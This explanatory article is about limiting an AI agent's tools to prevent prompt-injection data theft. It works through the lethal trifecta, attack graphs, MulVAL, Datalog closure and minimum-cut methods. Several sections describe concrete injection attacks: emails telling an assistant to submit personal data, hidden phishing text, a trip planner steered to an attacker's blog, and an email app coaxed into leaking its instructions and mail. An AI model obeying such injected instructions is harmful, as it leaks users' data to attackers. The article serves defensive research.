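# Choosing which capabilities to withhold from an AI agent at least cost to usefulness

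## What does it mean to withhold a capability at least cost?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools over several steps. A tool is ordinary software, such as a mail client or a database query, that a program outside the model runs at the model's request. In a typical job from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an agent finds mentions of an event in recent emails, summarises what happened and saves the summary to a file. It makes separate tool calls to search the mail, open the messages and write to the disk.

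In a tool call, the host program (the software that surrounds the model) first places a description of every available tool in the model's input. The model then writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The host, which holds the passwords and network connections, executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. These tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a user combine tools from different makers in one agent.

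A capability here is something an agent can do because it holds a tool or a permission. Permissions narrow what a tool can do, so an agent may be allowed to read a folder but not write to it. In older computer security, the word has a narrower meaning, an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access. Withholding a capability removes a means of acting but leaves the model's knowledge and skill unchanged. A model may be able to write a fraudulent letter, for example, but have no means of posting it. Some researchers do restrict the skill itself. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a way to suppress a model's knowledge of chosen subjects, such as chemistry, without degrading its other results.

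The principle of least privilege is that a component should hold only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the standard wording, that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies whether or not an attacker is present. In one of their examples, an airline lets a booking clerk make and cancel reservations but not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. The clerk doesn't need the list, so the airline loses nothing by withholding it. Withholding a dangerous authority does make an AI agent less useful when its job requires that authority, which is often the case.

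### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The main reason to worry about an agent's authority is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to redirect it. Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model directly.

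OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about restructuring materials, but its routine action items include an instruction for the reader's AI assistant to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. Criminals now use the technique too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The messages carried a baited attachment for the recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant, which could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent.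 Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

An injected instruction can only do as much harm as the agent's capabilities allow. In a post dated 16 June 2025, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that allows data theft: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send data out. Suppose an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages to an outside address. The attack needs all three, so removing any one of them stops the theft, even if the model would obey the email. *ASTELD* (2026), which applies the trifecta to OpenClaw, an agent with broad access to its user's own device, calls the result of such an attack an "authorization bypass", because the attacker acts with the authority the owner gave the agent.

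The trifecta covers only data theft. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. That attack depends on a reader trusting the summary and doesn't require private data to leave the office. An agent that can install software or edit its own memory files can cause harm in other ways. An organisation therefore has to decide which outcomes to forbid. The worked example below uses one forbidden outcome, data theft through the trifecta.

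"Attack surface" commonly means whatever an attacker can use. Anthropic uses the term broadly when discussing browser agents, counting every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible way in and every click or download as something to exploit. Here it means the capabilities an attacker could misuse, counted or weighted by severity.

### Refusing, checking and withholding

A developer can keep a tool in place and train the model to refuse injected instructions, which makes the model less likely to misuse the tool. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model resists them. Resistance has improved quickly. According to VentureBeat's review of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the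 time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July, Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the preceding Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September review of a later system card, notes a further improvement.

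These large gains weaken the case for giving up useful tools, but they are still only rates. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model "to never do X" yields a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs the model receives, and an attacker chooses those inputs. The same limit applies to training for least privilege, because the agent can still call the powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to prefer low-privilege tools and to escalate only as a last resort, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) penalises a model during training for using more authority than the task requires.

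Another option is to check each call after the model writes it and before the host executes it. This follows the rule Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. ChatGPT has such a check for outgoing links, called Safe Url. When it detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A check like this can block harmful calls to a tool while leaving the tool available for legitimate ones. But it has to tell the two apart, and an email to a customer can look much like an email to a thief. If the check is itself a language model, the guarantee is again statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an attacker can still exploit the 1% of cases missed by a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the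 time.

Withholding a capability means that nothing the model writes can invoke it. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing an agent's tools before a session starts, assumes that a tool the operator has not granted cannot be called, however an attacker manipulates the agent. The host program must enforce this, because deleting a tool's description from the model's input achieves little if the host would still execute a call to that tool by name.

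Withholding a tool removes its honest uses along with the harmful ones. An operator can reduce this loss by withholding the tool for one task or step instead of permanently. Withholding can also be combined with other defences, since a model trained to refuse and a check on each call still protect the remaining tools. Who handles each defence often depends on who controls what. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, assigns continuing work on prompt injection to the companies that build models, while the organisations that deploy agents can apply deterministic controls such as sandboxes and least-privilege access. A deploying office can decide which tools to connect even though it cannot retrain the model.

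### An office agent with six tools

Consider an agent that does clerical work for a small company. It holds six tools, and each belongs to one part of the trifecta.

| Tool | What it does | Part of the trifecta |
|---|---|---|
| W | fetches web pages | untrusted content |
| M | reads mail | untrusted content |
| F | opens private files | private data |
| C | queries the customer database | private data |
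| S | sends mail | sends data out |
| P | posts to an outside tracker | sends data out |

The forbidden outcome is that private data reaches an attacker. A dangerous combination is a set of capabilities that together allow a forbidden outcome, but would not if any one were removed. Here, any one tool from each class is enough, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 dangerous combinations. With M, C and S, an attacker can email a request, have the agent look up the customers and get the list back by email. With W, F and P, a web page can contain an instruction to paste a private file into a bug report on the outside tracker. Removing F blocks the second attack but not the first.

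Real tools can belong to more than one class. Willison describes a GitHub tool that covered the whole trifecta alone, because it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. He also warns that any tool that can make a web request can leak data through it, so a real W would often belong in two classes. A real mailbox also holds private data. The example ignores these overlaps to keep the arithmetic simple.

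The agent has five weekly tasks. Their values are invented and add up to 100, so a loss of 20 is a fifth of the agent's weekly usefulness.

| Task | Tools needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Answer customers | M, C, S | 40 |
| T2 Compile a web digest | W | 20 |
| T3 Mail a report | F, C, S | 15 |
| T4 Log a bug | M, P | 10 |
| T5 Sort the inbox | M | 15 |

A task fails if the agent lacks even one of the tools the task requires. Removing only one tool therefore loses the total value of the tasks that require it.

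| Tool removed | Tasks lost | Usefulness loss |
|---|---|---|
| W | T2 | 20 |
| M | T1, T4, T5 | 40 + 10 + 15 = 65 |
| F | T3 | 15 |
| C | T1, T3 | 40 + 15 = 55 |
| S | T1, T3 | 40 + 15 = 55 |
| P | T4 | 10 |

The six losses sum to 220, more than double the value of all the work, because a task that needs three tools appears three times in the table. The losses for single tools therefore cannot be added to find the loss from removing several. Removing C and S together loses 55, not 110, because the same two tasks depend on both. It would also be a poor choice, because the agent could still leak a private file through W, F and P, or through M, F and P.

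### The problem stated formally

Let $K$ be the set of all the agent's capabilities and $R$ the set that the operator removes. What remains is $K \setminus R$. Its closure, written $\mathrm{cl}(K \setminus R)$, is everything an attacker can reach from the remaining capabilities by applying all the rules of attack repeatedly, until nothing new turns up. Let $Z$ be the set of forbidden outcomes. Each task $i$ has a value $v_i$ and needs a set of capabilities $N_i$. The usefulness loss is the total value of the tasks that need something in $R$:

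$$L(R) = \sum_{i\,:\,N_i \cap R \neq \varnothing} v_i$$

The operator wants the removal with the smallest loss that leaves no forbidden outcome reachable:

$$\min_{R \subseteq K} L(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cl}(K \setminus R) \cap Z = \varnothing$$

For the office agent, the constraint means that $R$ must contain at least one tool from each of the eight dangerous combinations. Removing all six tools satisfies the constraint at a cost of 100, while removing none costs 0 but fails it. Six tools give 64 possible removals, few enough to check by hand. Luo and colleagues describe an operations assistant with 47 tools, which would have about 140 trillion. Defenders of computer networks face a similar problem when they choose which machines to patch and which connections to close.

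The statement simplifies by treating each task as needing a fixed set of tools, whereas a capable model may find a substitute. Luo and colleagues tested this by removing tools one at a time and rerunning the tasks. Their operations assistant used a command-line terminal in 31% of its runs on one class of task, but removing the terminal made no measurable difference because the agent read the same logs from cloud storage instead.

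The constraint also ignores how likely an attack is to succeed. It restricts a model that an attacker can fool once in a million attempts as much as one that follows every planted instruction. Now that refusal rates are so high, this arguably gives up too much usefulness for safety, and it does when the only risk is a minor leak. The worst-case rule is easier to defend where one successful attack would be ruinous, or where the attacker can easily try again, for example by sending another email.

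Sometimes no acceptable removal satisfies the constraint. Suppose the company will not give up more than 30 points of usefulness. T1 is worth 40, so it has to survive, and it needs M, C and S. Those three tools are themselves a dangerous combination, so data theft stays possible whatever else the company removes. The sensible question is then how much harm the company can rule out within its limit. Let $D(R)$ measure the harm still reachable after the removal, for example by adding up the severities of the forbidden outcomes that remain, or by counting the dangerous combinations still intact. With a limit $b$ on the loss, the problem becomes:

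$$\min_{R \subseteq K} D(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(R) \leq b$$

PRISM solves a problem of this second form. Luo and colleagues treat each tool as either on or off and draw a graph of which tools' outputs can feed which other tools. They assume the attacker gains a foothold at the most advantageous active tool, and measure the "blast radius", the share of all high-risk tools reachable from that foothold. The method searches for the set of active tools with the smallest blast radius while keeping the predicted task success rate above a chosen floor. Every task counts equally toward that rate, whereas the office example gives each task its own value.

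Across 325 benchmark tasks, PRISM cut the average number of tools available from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%, while task success fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. Most of the authority in these benchmarks was evidently like the airline clerk's passenger list, and could be removed with almost no loss of usefulness. The choice of which tools to remove mattered as well as the number. Without the part of the method that anticipates the attacker's choice of foothold, task success barely changed but the blast radius rose to 27.3%. Between the strictest and loosest settings tested for the permitted loss, a 2.7-point drop in task success came with a 7.6-point drop in blast radius.

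Luo and colleagues also ran 486 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, a public test set. The share in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% with every tool available to 6.1%. The models dated from 2024, and current ones would probably start from a much lower figure. The attacks that still succeeded were concentrated in tasks that required permission to write, where the agent needed the same authority the attacker wanted. The office agent's T1 is one such task.

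## How does an attack graph show which capabilities are dangerous together?

The office agent's dangerous combinations are easy to find by eye, because each tool has one role in a single kind of attack. Attacks on computer networks usually take several steps, each making the next possible. An intruder may break into a web server, use it to reach a file server that outsiders cannot contact directly, and replace a program there that an employee later runs. None of these weaknesses looks disastrous alone. An attack graph records the steps and the conditions each one needs, so that a defender can see which weaknesses together allow a forbidden outcome.

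Security teams once drew attack graphs by hand. In *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) describe teams covering floor-to-ceiling whiteboards with them, and judge drawing by hand impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes.

### Finding every attack with a model checker

A model checker is a program that takes a formal description of a system and a claim about it, then searches the system's possible states for one that breaks the claim. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps from the starting state to the violation. Engineers use model checkers to find bugs in circuits and protocols. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated generation and analysis of attack graphs*, used one to build the first attack graphs based on formal logic. They gave the checker a model of a network and the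 claim that the network never enters an unsafe state:

$$AG(\neg\,\text{unsafe})$$

$AG$ means "always, on every path". Every counterexample to this claim is an attack. Ordinary model checkers stop at one counterexample, so the team modified the model checker NuSMV to produce all of them as a single graph.

The test network had two machines behind a firewall and an intruder outside. The intruder wanted root access (full administrative control) on the second machine, which held a database, and could use four attack steps.

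| Attack step | Main preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in sshd, the secure login service | The intruder can reach sshd on the target | Root access on the target |
| Planting a trust file through ftp, the file transfer service | The intruder can reach ftp, and its directory is writable | The target accepts logins from any machine without a password |
| Remote login | The target trusts the intruder's current machine | Ordinary user access on the target |
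| Local overflow | User access on the target, which has a faulty program | Root access on the target |

Each node in this kind of graph represents one state of the whole network, defined by which services are running, which machines trust each other and what access the intruder has on each machine. Each edge is one attack step. The algorithm finds every state the intruder can reach from the start, then keeps only those from which an unsafe state is reachable, along with the edges between them. Sheyner and colleagues proved that the resulting graph contains every attack in the model and no irrelevant states.

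To learn which steps mattered, they used the checker to test every subset of the four. The intruder could succeed only with all four steps or with the three other than the sshd overflow. The trust file, the remote login and the local overflow are therefore dangerous together, and blocking any one of them protects the database. Blocking only the sshd overflow leaves the database exposed, but forces the intruder to set off the intrusion alarm.

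The small network had only 101 reachable snapshots. The team then added two machines, four more attack steps, several vulnerabilities and a more flexible firewall. The new model had 6,190 reachable snapshots, and its attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, according to *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004), which reprints the paper. Ou, Boyer and McQueen later ran the same tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph with 10 million edges (*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, 2006).

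Much of this growth comes from recording the order of steps that don't affect each other. Suppose an intruder can take ten such steps. Any subset of them may be complete at a given moment, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible snapshots, and the ten steps can be taken in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A defender choosing what to block mostly needs to know that the ten steps are possible.

### Assuming that the attacker never loses anything

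Researchers avoided this explosion by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses anything already gained. The order of independent steps then doesn't matter, so it is enough to check whether the attacker can ever get each privilege. Ou, Boyer and McQueen credit this use of the assumption to Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, who proposed a graph search based on it in 2002.

The graph then needs one node for each condition and one for each attack step, instead of one for each snapshot, so ten independent steps need ten step nodes plus nodes for their conditions. Researchers call this an exploit dependency graph. The number of possible privileges grows polynomially with network size (as a fixed power, such as the square). The search adds each privilege at most once, so it finishes in polynomial time. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*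 (Noel and colleagues, 2003) uses this representation to choose defences and contrasts its "low-order polynomial complexity" with the exponential growth of many earlier graphs.

The assumption isn't strictly true even for the small network above. In Jha and colleagues' full definition of the sshd overflow, the attack shuts down sshd on the target. This makes no difference here because the intruder has root access there by then and no longer needs the service, but a loss could matter in other cases. A model that leaves out losses can include attacks that would fail in practice, but it won't omit any that would work, provided that no step depends on something being absent. The defender may therefore be too cautious and block some harmless things.

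*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on monotonicity are "unable to represent real-world situations", and proposes rules that are more expressive but still scale better than model checking. Ou, Boyer and McQueen reply that nearly all attacks, including those in which the attacker loses something along the way, have their root cause in the network's configuration, so an analyst looking for that cause can usually ignore the losses.

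For an AI agent, monotonicity fits some capabilities better than others. Once a stranger's email or a private file has entered the model's input, it normally stays there for the rest of the session. But a single-use approval is gone once the agent uses it. And if the host program removes the mail tool as soon as the agent opens a web page, a monotone graph will still treat the agent as having both the mail tool and web access, and will show an attack that the host has prevented.

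### AND, OR and the rules of MulVAL

A dependency graph has to distinguish AND conditions, which hold only when all of their preconditions hold, from OR conditions, which hold when any one of them does. Attack trees, an older kind of diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into smaller ones, make the same distinction. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) describes OR branches as alternative ways to reach a goal and AND branches as the different steps needed to reach it. For the office agent, data theft is an AND condition with three preconditions. Exposure to untrusted content is an OR condition, because either W or M provides it.

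An ordinary graph of arrows cannot express AND without extra nodes. Spera (2026) explains this problem for AI agents in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. If an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second, no set of arrows can represent a result that needs two capabilities at once. Such a graph would show the office agent as able to leak data with the mail tool alone, or not at all. Spera checked 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% contained a step needing several earlier results together. This suggests that a graph without AND would misdescribe much of what agents do, but the runs were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often attacks involve such a step.

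Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) introduced MulVAL, a network analyser that expresses both kinds of condition in Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and rules. A fact might record that a certain web server has a certain flaw. A rule lists preconditions and a conclusion, and all the preconditions must hold, so each rule is an AND. Two rules with the same conclusion make an OR.

Under one central rule in MulVAL, a remote attacker can run any code on a machine under a network service's user account if the service has a flaw that gives remote attackers its privileges and the attacker can send traffic to it. Under another, an attacker who can run code on one machine can contact every machine that machine is allowed to contact. The rules, of which the 2005 version had only 24, describe general methods of attack. Particular flaws are entered as facts, so a new bug report usually adds a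 fact without changing a rule.

Ou, Boyer and McQueen draw the resulting graph for an intrusion that runs from a web server through a file server to an employee's workstation. The attacker can alter files on the file server either by exploiting a flaw in one of its programs or by taking advantage of careless sharing settings. Both routes require control of the web server first. The graph has an OR at the file server with an AND beneath each alternative, and the web server appears under both. A defender can see that securing the web server closes both routes, while fixing the faulty program closes only one.

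They also proved that the size of such a graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. The rule that can be applied most often covers moving from one machine to another. Each application involves two machines, so $N$ machines allow at most about $N^2$ applications.

A small real case in the 2005 paper shows why combinations matter to a defender. On a network with seven hundred users, a scanner reported four flaws on the workstations. MulVAL showed that only one of them, in an image library, let an outside attacker reach users' files. The other three were in the core of the operating system and required access to the machine, which only trusted users had. The administrators patched only the library, because fixing the other flaws would have meant restarting machines that had been running for months.

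MulVAL is still in use. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) extends it to attacks through software suppliers, and *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) keeps its reasoning engine for AI agents that look for security holes.

### Computing the closure

A standard algorithm finds the closure of a set of starting facts by keeping a counter of unmet preconditions for each rule:

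1. Set each rule's counter to its number of preconditions. For each fact, list the rules that need it.
2. Mark the starting facts as known and put them in a queue.
3. Take a fact from the queue, and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. If a counter reaches zero, the rule fires. If its conclusion is new, mark it as known and add it to the queue.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty. The known facts are the closure.

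Each fact passes through the queue at most once, and each precondition causes at most one subtraction. With $n$ facts and $m$ rules of at most $k$ preconditions each, the running time is therefore $O(n + mk)$, which is linear in the size of the input. Spera notes that rescanning every rule after each change would take $O(nmk)$.

Attack graphs can handle circular rules. In MulVAL, an attacker with root access can alter program files, and an attacker who can alter program files can gain root access. These two rules apply only after another rule has given the attacker one of those capabilities.

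The office agent needs seven rules. Rules 1 to 6 each link one tool to the part of the trifecta it provides. Under rule 7, data theft is possible if all three parts are present. When the agent has every tool, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Fact taken from the queue | Counter that changes | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rule 1: 1 → 0 | Untrusted content |
| M | Rule 2: 1 → 0 | None (already known) |
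| F | Rule 3: 1 → 0 | Private data |
| C | Rule 4: 1 → 0 | None (already known) |
| S | Rule 5: 1 → 0 | Way out |
| P | Rule 6: 1 → 0 | None (already known) |
| Untrusted content | Rule 7: 3 → 2 | None |
| Private data | Rule 7: 2 → 1 | None |
| Way out | Rule 7: 1 → 0 | Data theft |
| Data theft | None | None |

To test a removal, the operator leaves the withheld tools out of the starting queue and runs the algorithm again. If C and S are withheld, the counter of rule 7 still reaches zero because F and P remain. If the operator withholds F and C instead, the counter stops at 1 and data theft stays out of the closure. The operator can therefore check whether a given removal is safe with one quick run, but choosing the safe removal that reduces usefulness least is much harder.

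The dangerous combinations come from working backwards through the graph. At an OR, the analyst lists the alternatives. At an AND, the analyst takes one alternative from each precondition and puts them together. For data theft this gives

$$(W \lor M) \land (F \lor C) \land (S \lor P),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Multiplying it out yields the eight combinations from the office example. In larger graphs, where one tool can serve several purposes, the analyst must also discard any set that contains a smaller dangerous one.

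*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that capability rules of this kind are equivalent to Datalog without variables. Database researchers have studied the backwards calculation for years as "why-provenance", and their methods also apply to agents.

It is also easy to check whether a particular set of $b$ capabilities is a dangerous combination. This takes $b + 1$ runs of the closure algorithm, one with the full set and one with each member removed in turn. Spera classes this check as coNP-complete, which would mean it has no known fast algorithm, but that can't be right for the definition the paper gives, because the $b + 1$ runs take only polynomial time. Listing all the combinations can take very long. With ten tools in each part of the trifecta, there are 1,000 combinations, but the graph stays small because it stores only the 31 rules that produce them.

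### Adding prompt injection to MulVAL

The rules for the office agent assume that an agent may obey untrusted content it reads. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) breaks that assumption into smaller conditions, extending MulVAL to applications in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Its facts record which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange data, which model each agent runs on, and which safeguards are missing. Its rules cover attacks such as prompt injection and excessive agency, where an agent acts beyond its intended role.

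One of the two test applications plans trips. One agent picks the destination from the user's request, another researches it on the web, and a third writes the itinerary. In the attack, a request for a trip to Palermo also contains an instruction to favour a blog the attacker controls. The research agent visits the blog and reads hidden text recommending a bar at coordinates the attacker chose, and the final itinerary includes a stop there.

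ATAG's rule for excessive agency has five preconditions, and the research agent meets all of them.

| Precondition | How the trip planner meets it |
|---|---|
| An earlier agent is vulnerable to prompt injection | Another rule derives this for the destination agent, which takes user input without filtering it |
| The earlier agent passes data to this one | The destination agent sends its output to the research agent |
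| A model has a known weakness to malicious outside content | The database lists this weakness for GPT-4o-mini |
| This agent runs on that model | The research agent runs on GPT-4o-mini |
| This agent exchanges data with the internet | The research agent browses the web |

In the closure algorithm, this rule would start with a counter of five. Cutting off the research agent's internet access would leave the counter at one, and the attack would disappear from the graph. Adding an input filter to the destination agent would also remove the attack, because the rule for prompt injection requires the filter to be missing. This assumes that the filter stops every attack, but filters miss some, so an application can appear safe in the graph when an attacker needs only a few more attempts to succeed.

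The other test application uses five agents to answer email. Gandhi and colleagues first sent it a message that threatened an agent with termination and asked for the agent's hidden instructions, and the reply contained them. A later message, written as an urgent work request, got the application to search the mailbox for emails with subjects such as "Confidential" and send back their senders, subjects and opening words. ATAG's graphs contained every step of both attacks.

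This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the published rules follow the two attacks almost step by step, so the graphs were almost bound to include them. A better test would be to apply rules written for one application to another and see whether they reveal attacks that nobody had planned. The email rules also treat leaking the hidden instructions as a precondition for stealing mail. If an operator prevented only the leak, the theft would disappear from the graph, even though an attacker who guessed the right wording could skip the leak and send the later message directly.

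People have to supply many of ATAG's facts, and Gandhi and colleagues call the method "semi-automated". Someone must describe the application, including its agents, connections and missing safeguards. The weaknesses come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built from three papers and their own attacks. It has 44 records on 37 model versions, and each new model needs new records. A record includes an attack's success rate if the source reports one, such as 64% for one attack on a small Llama 3 model, but the rules treat a weakness as either present or absent.

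ATAG uses the success rates to rank attack paths, multiplying the risks along each one. This makes sense if the steps succeed or fail independently. But both test applications ran every agent on the same model, so an attack that works on one agent may well work on the next.

A more basic gap for someone deciding which tools to withhold is that none of ATAG's published rules uses its facts about which tools each agent holds. Deleting a tool from the description would therefore leave the graph unchanged. Only deleting the agent's recorded contact with the internet or a mail server would change it.

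### Listing what each tool can do

Most of MulVAL's input came from existing tools. For a simulated network of 2,000 machines, scanners supplied 12,022 lines and a firewall tool supplied another 3,342. The administrator supplied about 3,000 lines, nearly all recording where data was stored. A public database called ICAT described the effect of each flaw, including whether an attacker could exploit it remotely and what the attacker would gain. These descriptions were incomplete in a way that matters for agents. ICAT could label a flaw as a loss of confidentiality without stating which information would leak, so MulVAL had no rules for such flaws. MulVAL could analyze 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the scanner's definitions.

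No comparable scanner exists for an agent's tools. The graph needs an entry for each tool that records whose text it brings in, what private data it can read, where it can write or send data, and whether it can run code. ATAG's database sorts tools into seven categories, such as code execution and access to outside services, and records whether each can read or write. These categories are too broad for the office agent, because a read-only connection to an internal service could return customer records or the canteen menu, and only the customer records count toward the trifecta.

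Tools that run arbitrary code are the hardest to describe because their stated purpose places almost no limit on what they can do. Suppose the company gives its agent a seventh tool, X, which runs code on an office computer with access to the private files and the internet. X can download a web page, open a file and send it out, so it needs a rule for each part of the trifecta. X is therefore a dangerous combination by itself, and withholding F and C no longer prevents data theft. If the company blocks X from the network but still lets it read the files, X becomes a third source of private data, alongside F and C. There are then 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 dangerous combinations, and none consists of X alone.

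The entry for X therefore has to include the user account on the computer where it runs, the files and passwords it can reach, and the permitted network connections. MulVAL already has rules for an attacker who can run code on a machine under some account, and an attacker who controls X is in much the same position. An analyst could connect X to those rules and use an ordinary network scanner to collect the facts about the computer. Someone still has to write the entries for the mail client and the customer database by hand, and the graph will omit any route that depends on an effect they leave out.

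## When does a minimum cut find the cheapest removals?

The closure algorithm tests one removal at a time. That is enough for the office agent's 64 possible removals, but an assistant with 47 tools has far too many to test. For some attack graphs, a much faster method directly computes the safe removal that reduces usefulness the least.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

The method grew out of a question about railways. Ford and Fulkerson (1956), in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, considered how to send as much freight as possible from one city (the source) to another (the sink) through a rail network in which each link has a limited capacity. According to Schrijver, in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, their motivation was a long-secret report on the Soviet railways that Harris and Ross wrote in 1955 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.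 The lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005) reproduce the report's map. Harris and Ross found a maximum flow of 163,000 tons from Russia to Eastern Europe, and marked as "the bottleneck" a set of links whose capacities add up to the same amount.

The two figures had to agree. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from source to sink. All the freight must cross every cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved that the largest flow is always exactly as large as the smallest cut:

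$$\max_{\text{flows}} \ \text{value of the flow} \;=\; \min_{\text{cuts } D} \ \sum_{e \in D} c(e)$$

Here $c(e)$ is the capacity of link $e$. Their proof covers links that carry traffic both ways, but the theorem also holds for one-way links, the kind in an attack graph. Dantzig and Fulkerson (1955), in *On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks*, derived the theorem from linear programming theory and let the cities have capacities too.

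A defender can use the theorem by replacing each capacity with the cost of preventing an attack step. The minimum cut is then the cheapest set of steps whose prevention separates the attacker from the goal. The maximum flow no longer represents anything physical, but it proves that no cheaper cut exists.

The intrusion that runs from a web server through a file server to an employee's workstation makes a small example. The prices are invented.

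| Attack step | Change that prevents it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to web server | Replace the web server's software | 30 |
| Web server to file server, through a faulty program | Patch the program | 5 |
| Web server to file server, through careless sharing | Tighten the sharing settings | 8 |
| File server to workstation | Stop employees running shared programs | 20 |

The standard algorithm starts with no flow, finds a route with spare capacity, sends as much along it as it can carry, and repeats. A route may also run backwards along a link that already carries flow, which undoes part of an earlier choice. In this network the algorithm sends 5 units through the faulty program and 8 through the sharing settings, which leaves no route with spare capacity. The defender then marks every machine still reachable from the source along links with spare capacity, which here is only the web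 server. The full links leading out of the marked area are the minimum cut. Patching the program and tightening the settings removes these links, whose capacities total 13. No other cut has a lower total, and securing the web server instead would total 30.

Computers can find a minimum cut very quickly. *Almost-Optimal Approximation Algorithms for Global Minimum Cut in Directed Graphs* (Mosenzon, 2025) builds on algorithms that find an exact minimum cut between two given points of a graph with $m$ edges in time $m^{1+o(1)}$, only slightly more than proportional to the size of the graph. *Directed Global Minimum Cut in Almost-Linear Time* (October 2026) gives an equally fast algorithm for a harder problem, in which the algorithm must also choose the two points. An attack graph has a known start and goal, so it needs only the easier version, and a program could recompute the cut while an agent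 works.

Withholding a tool usually deletes a node, not an edge. *Applications of Maximum Flow* (Erickson, 2016) gives the usual conversion, which replaces each node $v$ with two nodes, $v_{\text{in}}$ and $v_{\text{out}}$, joined by an edge whose capacity is the usefulness lost by removing $v$. Edges that entered $v$ now enter $v_{\text{in}}$, and edges that left $v$ now leave $v_{\text{out}}$. If the operator can remove only tools, all the original edges get infinite capacity so that no minimum cut includes them. An ordinary minimum cut of the new graph then gives the set of tools to withhold with the least total loss of usefulness.

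### When the answer is exact

A minimum cut is guaranteed to find the removals that reduce usefulness least if each removal deletes a single edge or node, no attack step needs two conditions at once, and the total loss of usefulness is the sum of the separate losses from each removal.

The rule about conditions allows a step to require two things if one of them matters only to that step. For example, breaking into the file server requires both control of the web server and a faulty program. The faulty program matters only to this step, so deleting the step's edge is the same as patching the program. A minimum cut can fail to find the best removals when an attacker has to combine two things from different parts of the graph.

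An attack may also have several possible starting points (sources) or goals (sinks). Ford and Fulkerson note that the theorem still holds as long as traffic may run from any source to any sink. The defender adds an artificial source with a link of unlimited capacity to every starting point, and an artificial sink with such a link from every goal. The theorem does not always hold if each source has its own sink. Ford and Fulkerson give a small example in which the minimum cut has a capacity of 4 but the largest flow is 3. A company might face this problem if it had to keep salaries off the tracker and customer records out of the mail, but allowed salaries in the mail and customer records on the tracker.

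### When one removal deletes many edges

In the snapshot graphs that a model checker produces, the same attack step labels many edges, because the intruder can take it in many situations. Fixing the underlying flaw deletes all of those edges at once. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (Zhang, 2020) studies this version, in which every edge has a label and weights belong to labels rather than edges, so each fix counts once however many edges it deletes. If every edge has its own label, the problem is an ordinary minimum cut.

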